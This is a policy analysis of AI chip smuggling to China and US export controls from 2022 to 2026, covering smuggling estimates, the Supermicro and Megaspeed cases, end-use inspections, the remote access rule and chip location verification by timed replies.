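No AI chip on sale today checks whether a government has licensed its owner, so the export rules in force since October 2022 rely on what buyers declare and what inspectors can see. Smugglers had probably supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Evasion gives officials a reason to ask for stricter rules, which is how critics expect controls to spread. The record of smuggling since 2022 also makes it possible to estimate what policing every AI-capable chip would take.

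### How chips leave the legal market

In the simplest smuggling route, someone buys chips in a country where the seller needs no licence and resells them to a customer in China. On a larger scale, a front company orders chips as if for its own data centre and passes them on. China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls, so the last dealer in the chain can advertise openly. In 2024 New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell controlled chips, and one dealer described a single order of 2,000.

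Customers in China can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. The estimates of smuggling exclude these rentals because no chips enter China.

### From hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands

In October 2023, the best guess of the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) was that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly the low thousands. It estimated about 140,000 for 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

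Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the 2024 estimate by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Relying largely on press interviews with dealers, they estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The middle values, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, give a total of 120,000. The highest figure for chips per dealer is nearly 60 times the lowest, so the method can give the order of magnitude but not much more.

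Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate combines two methods. One extends the dealer calculation to 2025. The other starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to prosecutors and journalists, smugglers diverted or buyers cannot account for, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling.

| Estimate | Year covered | Middle figure (chips) | Range (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds | Up to the low thousands |
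| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

Many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI's total for the two years is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The least certain input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI guesses about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If all 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents had reached China, the true total would be 375,000 at a share of 80% and 3 million at a share of 10%. Epoch AI's final range is narrower because it discounts allegations that may be false and combines this method with the dealer method. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed,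 account for about 90% of the alleged total.

The controls have made AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China without keeping them out. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's stock. But buyers have good reasons to pay. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) points out that American chips are faster and more plentiful than those Chinese companies can buy legally, and have more mature software. Tightening the rules also increases demand for smuggled chips. In roughly the three months after the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips, according to the Financial Times.

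### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Wally Liaw (a co-founder), Steven Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Willy Sun (a broker). The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user, and that a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

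Supermicro's compliance staff were suspicious of the customer, held up its orders and began audits. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) explains how the defendants allegedly got past these checks. They arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases to make the customer seem to have enough data-centre space. They also filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of the servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and putting them on the copies.

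An electricity bill would have been harder to fake than a lease. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, which would draw more than 100 megawatts at full load, including the servers around them.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its employees deceived it, though it had broken export rules before (Fortune, 2026). Sun's plea supports the government's account of the scheme, but Liaw has not yet been tried.

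### Megaspeed and Nvidia's denials

The Megaspeed case is larger in some respects and much less settled. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so, about 37%, have not been publicly accounted for. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, since they could be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

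US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The Commerce Department's part of the investigation then stalled, according to a New York Times report cited in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. Listed companies need a licence to receive American goods and rarely get one. One of the six is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls the listing "erroneous", according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

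Nvidia had long played down the problem. In December 2025 it said it did not see widespread smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. Senator Elizabeth Warren says Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

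On 3 December 2026 Huang told that committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Senators also questioned Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless.

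The Justice Department has found no evidence that Huang knowingly sent restricted technology to China (The Korea Times, 2026, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*). This finding is based on its investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was not a target, and it could change. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated on 6 December that there was no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). Members of Congress are less satisfied. After hearing Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast said that the company had probably had the controls of a video-game chipmaker (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

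Nvidia has since promised tracking software, a new compliance chief and a board committee on export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

### Statements, records and visits

Buyers of controlled chips usually sign an end-user statement naming the final user and the chips' intended use. Because a front company can sign a false one, officials compare these statements with other records, such as shipping documents, licence applications and intelligence reports, to identify sales that look risky.

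BIS officers then visit some of the buyers. They rate a visit favourable if the goods are there and in proper use, unfavourable if something is wrong, and unverified if they could not finish the check. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after the goods had shipped, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of all checks. There were only 11 such officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none, according to the text of a bill on congress.wiki. Each officer therefore averaged about 147 checks a year, or three a week, across six or seven countries.

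The chance of a visit from inspectors is small. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year and 174 checks on them, about one for every 10,000. Few of those exports were AI chips, and BIS chooses risky exports to check, so a large order of servers is more likely to be checked than the average export. But auditors found that the agency had lost track of some checks. Of 642 approved over five years, 99 were still open and 23 had never been carried out. After 13 checks that went badly, staff had not put the Chinese company on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors and accepted their recommendations.

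Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that its investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, the administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 posts. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. To make shipments easier to follow, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills.

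### Why a check of 60 chips can be enough

Random sampling, which Shavit proposed for catching illegal training runs, also works for missing chips. Suppose a buyer of 1,000 chips has illegally sold 50 of them, or 5%. If an inspector draws 60 serial numbers at random from the original seller's records and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are still there is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

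The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends heavily on the share that is missing and hardly at all on how many the buyer bought. Sixty random draws work about as well on 100,000 chips as on 1,000.

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 draws find a gap | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (the reported gap at Megaspeed) | Nearly 100% | 7 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
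| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Inspectors must use the seller's records to choose which chips to check, because a sample taken from the shelves can't include chips that are missing.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer cannot change what the inspector will see, which may not hold if the visit is announced. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that the American embassy, or in some countries the local government, first sends the buyer a letter identifying the transactions being checked. With a few days' warning, the owner of the 1,000 chips could borrow 50 from another site and put the missing chips' serial-number stickers on them. If the inspector reads only the stickers, the chance of discovering the missing chips falls from 95% to zero.

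Fakes also make missing chips harder to detect. If the owner replaces the 50 missing chips with dummies and the inspector recognises one dummy in ten, each draw has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud, and 60 draws have a 26% chance. A larger sample would not have helped in the Supermicro case, because the warehouse was allegedly full of dummies, but plugging in a single server might have been enough to expose them.

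Either surprise visits or same-day visits to all of a company's sites would restore most of the lost power. But American officers have no right to enter buildings in Malaysia or China, so BIS can only punish a refusal. If a foreign government blocks a check, the agency can put the buyer on its Unverified List, and after 60 more days without a check it begins moving the buyer to the Entity List.

### The same methods for every AI-capable chip

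A domestic licence would avoid some of these problems, because officials could inspect businesses and demand shops' records under their own country's laws, without going through an embassy. The number of owners would make this difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, most of them only a few years old, so makers probably sell several million data-centre chips a year. Most go to a small number of companies, which install them by the thousand. If a country had 1,000 large sites and inspectors visited each one once a year to check 60 chips, they would make fewer visits than BIS already makes abroad.

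At 2024 rates, makers sell roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards a year. If a quarter go to Americans, a US licence requirement would cover about 9 million new cards a year, plus those already in people's homes. BIS dealt with about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each. Nine million applications would be about 300 times as many, but a simple form might take an official only ten minutes, in which case about 830 full-time staff could process them.

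Finding the people who ignored the law would be much harder. If 5% of the new cards, or 450,000, ended up with unlicensed owners, sixty random visits would probably still uncover at least one. At a company with 1,000 chips, a single gap is enough for the government to cut off its supply and investigate the rest. But a gap in one household gives no information about the next, so the sixty visits would catch about three people and miss nearly all the others. To find half of them, inspectors would have to visit 4.5 million homes. That would take about 31,000 inspectors at the 147 checks a year that each BIS officer abroad manages, and 4,500 even at 1,000 visits a year. Each visit would usually need the owner's consent or a warrant.

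Many of the gaps would also be innocent, because people sell old cards, give them to relatives and throw them away without telling anyone. A data centre that lost 50 chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each would be expected to explain the loss.

With 450,000 untracked cards in separate homes, a rule against giant training runs could still work, but a rule against running a dangerous model at home would fail.

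A licence on all AI-capable hardware would cover most new laptops and many phones as well as graphics cards, because they can hold a model with four billion weights stored at four bits each. Makers sell roughly 250 million personal computers and 1.2 billion smartphones a year. No inspectorate could visit all their owners, so to enforce the licence a government would have to make the devices report on themselves. Congress has been considering such a requirement, called location verification, but only for exported AI chips.

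## 2025 to 2026: export licences extend to more countries and to rented computing

Smuggled chips usually pass through a country where the seller needs no licence. In January 2025, during Joe Biden's last week as president, BIS tried to close that route by requiring a licence to export AI chips to almost any country. It abandoned the plan within four months. Since then it has loosened the rules on selling some fast chips to China, and tightened them on selling chips to some of China's neighbours and to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

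### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export data-centre AI chips to any country. Its exceptions and review policies divided countries into three tiers.

| Countries | Terms for data-centre chips |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that promised not to pass the chips on |
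| Most others, including India, Israel and Poland | Licence, normally granted until the country reached its allocation |
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Licence, with refusal presumed |

Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The New Carlisle data centre alone has 14 times that much computing power. A country that gave Washington security assurances could import twice as much. A data-centre company that passed a security review had its own limit in each country, which started at about 40,000 H100s and rose to 320,000 by 2027. BIS set these limits to keep middle-tier countries about a year behind the clusters that frontier training would need. American companies that wanted a single approval to build around the world had to keep at least half their AI computing in the United States.

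The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would presume refusal outside the 18 partner countries. Published weights were exempt, as were those of any model less capable than the best published one, because anyone could already download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight models improved. By January 2026 Kimi K2.5 had matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, so on that measure Grok 4 might already have become exempt. BIS's plan to stop controlling capabilities that were already public runs against the slide argument, in which officials respond to cheap, capable models by lowering the threshold.

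BIS made a similar choice about gaming cards. The RTX 4090 is fast enough to fall in the same control category as the H100, so a worldwide licence requirement would have covered its sale in Paris and Toronto. To prevent this, BIS extended an existing exception for chips outside the data-centre category to every country not under an arms embargo. Sales of the card to China still needed a notice, and officials reviewing those notices would now also consider memory speed and whether the buyer planned to build a cluster.

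Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days earlier, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused some confusion about the older rules it had amended. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence under the 2023 rule, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports.

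### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of about 2,370 and density of 2.9 were just below the levels at which a seller had to notify BIS. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which suited the chip to running language models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed, now needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

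On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and has more memory than either. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision in January. BIS now judges applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is over the TPP limit.

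The seller has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

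If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 200,000 to China.

Unlike the higher limits of the 1990s, the new policy still requires sellers to apply for a licence, and BIS can resume refusing licences without changing the list of controlled chips. Oddly, a Chinese company can now hope to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes refusal if the same company wants them for one in Malaysia.

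### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could still rent time abroad on chips they could not import. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that this was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024 (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*).

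US officials had tried to address rented computing several times. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help hackers, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The Diffusion Rule made buyers in partner countries promise not to rent companies from elsewhere enough computing to train a controlled model. In May 2025 BIS warned chip sellers to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, in case the models had military uses.

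A new rule in November 2026 went much further. It uses "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because on 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies and does not require agencies to rewrite existing rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. An H100 that counted as an AI chip in 2023 is therefore an SI chip now, and the rule is not limited to machines smarter than people. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

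### The remote access rule

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and other law firms' summaries explain how it works. Before shipping controlled chips or servers, a seller has to work through these steps:

1. It finds out whether the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States. American data centres are exempt, even those with Chinese customers.
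2. It identifies the data centre's customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. It adds customers from other countries that train models for such companies or supply models to them.
4. It adds up the computing power that the data centre provides, or will provide, to all of them.
5. If the total is above 12 million TPP, it applies for a licence, which BIS considers case by case.

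According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 334 B200s exceed the limit. Chips at separate sites count together if the sites share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two sites.

The seller must collect evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the operator will not or cannot supply it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Data-centre operators are also directly liable. An operator that starts serving a Chinese customer above the limit needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that the requirement also applies to data centres that American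 companies run abroad.

Recommender systems, which rank or suggest products or content, such as the next video on a social network, are exempt. The exemption covers only computing that a customer uses for nothing else, and the seller has to report it. A system that also writes product descriptions does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the introduction to the rule contradicts the exemption by suggesting that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

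The exemption is also the first part of these controls to depend on the program a chip runs. BIS relies on the customer's statement, which an inspector would struggle to check from outside. It did not ask for the program-blocking computer that Doctorow thought nobody could build.

### One data centre in Osaka

Suppose a Japanese company runs 2,000 H100s in Osaka and rents 500 of them to a Chinese games studio. Their combined score is 7.9 million TPP, so nobody needs a licence.

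In December the company agrees to rent 300 more chips to a start-up in Singapore that is training a model for a Chinese bank. These chips count towards the total because the work is for the bank, even though the start-up is not Chinese. The total rises to 800 chips and 12.7 million TPP, so the Japanese company needs an American licence to let the start-up log in, even though the chips stay in Osaka. If it rented the start-up only 250 chips, the total would be 11.9 million TPP and it would not need a licence.

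This assumes that BIS adds the two customers' totals together, as most of the law firms' summaries suggest. Katten advises operators to keep a total for each group of related customers, and if BIS counted that way, each customer would be well under the limit.

Next, the company orders 1,000 more H100s. The American seller asks for the company's customer records, and the company refuses because its contracts promise confidentiality. Unless the seller can settle the question another way, it has to apply for a licence.

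Suppose instead that the games studio had been renting 1,100 of the 2,000 chips since 2024. BIS says the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many companies had understood that renting was legal, and National Law Review ridicules the idea that it had been prohibited all along.

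The limit slows Chinese customers' computing more than it restricts how much they can eventually do. At 30% of top speed, 750 H100s perform about 7 × 10^24 operations a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could also rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to use them all for one training run.

### Six countries where the buyer needs a licence

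A stricter rule applies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Exporting controlled chips to these countries now requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. A Malaysian company in Johor therefore needs a licence for a server that an American competitor there can import without one. BIS can add countries to the list.

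Shops in these countries may also need licences for the RTX 4090 unless one of the remaining exceptions applies. This would widen the controls for consumers, but through a rule about smuggling.

In July 2026 BIS agreed to let the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence, in return for investment in American data centres, among other things (BIS's *News and Updates*). Everyone else in the country needs a licence under the November rule.

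BIS also required factories that make or package chips to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, wherever the chips are going, unless BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed them. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from having their designs made abroad. But designers in Israel, an American ally, also cannot qualify for the easier "authorised" status, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

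### Two bills, and the question of authority

WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives BIS all the power it has claimed. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rented computing. The bill would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled chips over a network. In principle that could include chips in American data centres, which the November rule does not cover. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* notes, but the Senate has not.

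A company could sue BIS on the ground that defeated the FCC's broadcast flag, but the case would be harder to win because export-control law exempts BIS from most of the usual procedure for challenging regulations.

The AI Overwatch Act would require the government to tell Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and would give Congress 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with arms sales. The bill would also make it easier for trusted American companies to ship chips to other countries. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it after Trump's announcement about the H200. His committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

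### Wider in some ways, narrower in others

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Licence for AI chips worldwide and for some model weights | Wider, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 to China | Wider |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the worldwide rule | Narrower |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 applications for China judged case by case | Looser |
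| July 2026 | Approved buyers in the UAE exempt | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for rented computing and five more countries; worldwide rule and weights control withdrawn | Wider than the rules in force, narrower than the rule withdrawn |

Critics can fairly say that part of this record fits their prediction. After Chinese companies that could not buy chips rented them instead, BIS extended its control from shipping a chip to using it, much as it had extended the 2022 rule after Nvidia designed the A800. BIS described the Diffusion Rule as "a logical extension" of its earlier controls. In November 2026, under a president of the other party, it used the same phrase for the remote access rule, according to The Vanguard USA.

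The duties now fall on more people too. Sellers have to know their customers' customers, and Katten advises banks that lend to data centres to check them as well. For the Japanese company in Osaka, the rule now limits what a chip's owner may do with it in its own building, rather than exports in any ordinary sense. This is very close to a domestic licence, except that a foreign government issues it.

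But the customers that trigger the rule are foreign companies, and nobody in the United States reaches the limit. The only control on AI models in this record applied to exports, and BIS withdrew it without replacing it. Chip controls then widened because of smuggling and the renting of computing power, not because controls on models had failed.

Politics probably explains some of the timing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier over the relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said this controversy drove the new rule. The satellite rules also followed a scandal, but the new chip rules may not last as long because BIS could loosen them without Congress.

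### Do the controls help Huawei?

Some opponents argue that the controls create the competition they are meant to prevent. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy from Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips. Huawei then earns the money to improve its products, and programmers learn to write software for them. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS made a milder version of the argument in January 2026, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

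The usual reply is that Huawei was short of factories, not customers, because the United States also restricts the machines and high-bandwidth memory that advanced chips need. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If Epoch AI's middle estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips is right, smugglers may have supplied more chips that year than Huawei did. China had also been funding its own chip industry since long before 2022, and its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them, so selling American chips would not have persuaded them to give up on Huawei.

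This reply is convincing for the first few years, while Huawei's factories limit its output. It is weaker for a control meant to last a decade, because guaranteed customers help a company expand. European satellite makers learned to do without American parts, although they started with much more of the necessary technology. People who expect the most important advances in AI within a few years have good reason to accept this drawback, but it is harder to justify for those who expect a long competition.

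Foreign chips would also complicate any attempt to license all AI hardware, since a rule on Nvidia's products does not automatically cover Huawei's. BIS tried to address this in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, reasoning that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A foreign company that ignores the warning risks losing access to American goods, but BIS has few ways of finding out whose chips are in a data centre in China.

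## May 2025 to December 2026: chip tracking goes from a bill to the defence package

Sellers usually have no duty to find out where AI chips go after delivering them abroad. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act to change that.

The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. By 5 December, leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, wrote that day that Congress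 was likely to pass the measure by the end of the year (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would now bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's B200 for at least 18 months. The White House usually lobbies for final changes while negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions of the defence bill, and these measures have already survived that stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop another chip measure from the defence bill.

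### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The best-known way to track a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sits at a known place such as Singapore, and the check works as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
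3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key listed for that chip.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of delay. A reply in 4 ms therefore proves that the chip is within 400 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore, however good its connection.

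The owner can slow the reply down but cannot make it travel faster than light, so tampering can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A relay in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because it would still have to fetch the signature from the chip in Shenzhen.

| Fastest reply to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What an official learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore or just across the border |
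| 4 ms | 400 km | It could be as far away as Kuala Lumpur |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | It is not on the Chinese mainland or Hainan island |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow connection |

Real signals take longer than the minimum because cables bend and routers add delays. *AI compute governance*, an online post about the method, gives an example where the network is six times slower than light in fibre. A chip would then have to be within 100 km of the landmark to reply in 6 ms, although that reply would prove only that it was within 600 km. Honest owners with poor connections could therefore fail the test.

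Delays can only make the chip seem farther away, so the landmark can improve its estimate by repeating the test and using only the fastest of a hundred replies. Adding landmarks also improves accuracy. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, and suggests that a firmware update could add the feature to existing chips.

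Satellite positioning (GPS) is much more precise, but a dishonest owner can feed a receiver false signals. For that reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favours timed replies. Officials only need to know that a chip is not in China, not which building it is in.

The method is less useful close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 ms to rule out a chip in China, and few ordinary connections are that fast.

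### Stolen keys and silent chips

Timing shows where the private key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every message on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to do this. They propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks in its hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

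Extracting keys from thousands of chips would still be much harder than moving serial-number stickers. In the Supermicro case, defendants allegedly put the serial numbers of missing servers on non-working copies. That trick would have failed if the chips had been required to sign a random number, because the copies could not have done so.

A simpler way to cheat is to unplug the chip from the internet. The landmark then gets no reply, which shows that the chip is unreachable but not where it is. But if a company tracked a million chips and 1% of them were being repaired or moved on a given day, 10,000 would fail to reply for legitimate reasons. Officials would have to look for patterns, such as several hundred chips from one order that all stayed offline for a month.

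Tracking also does nothing about computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips are where they should be. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a GPU in Singapore would have the same location whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

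### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It tested methods of location verification against four requirements. A method had to give checkable results, be accurate enough, resist tampering, and work repeatedly.

CSET compared inspections on site, by post and by video, along with inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only on-site inspections and geolocation by timed replies met all four requirements. The others were too easy to cheat, and some were also inaccurate or hard to check.

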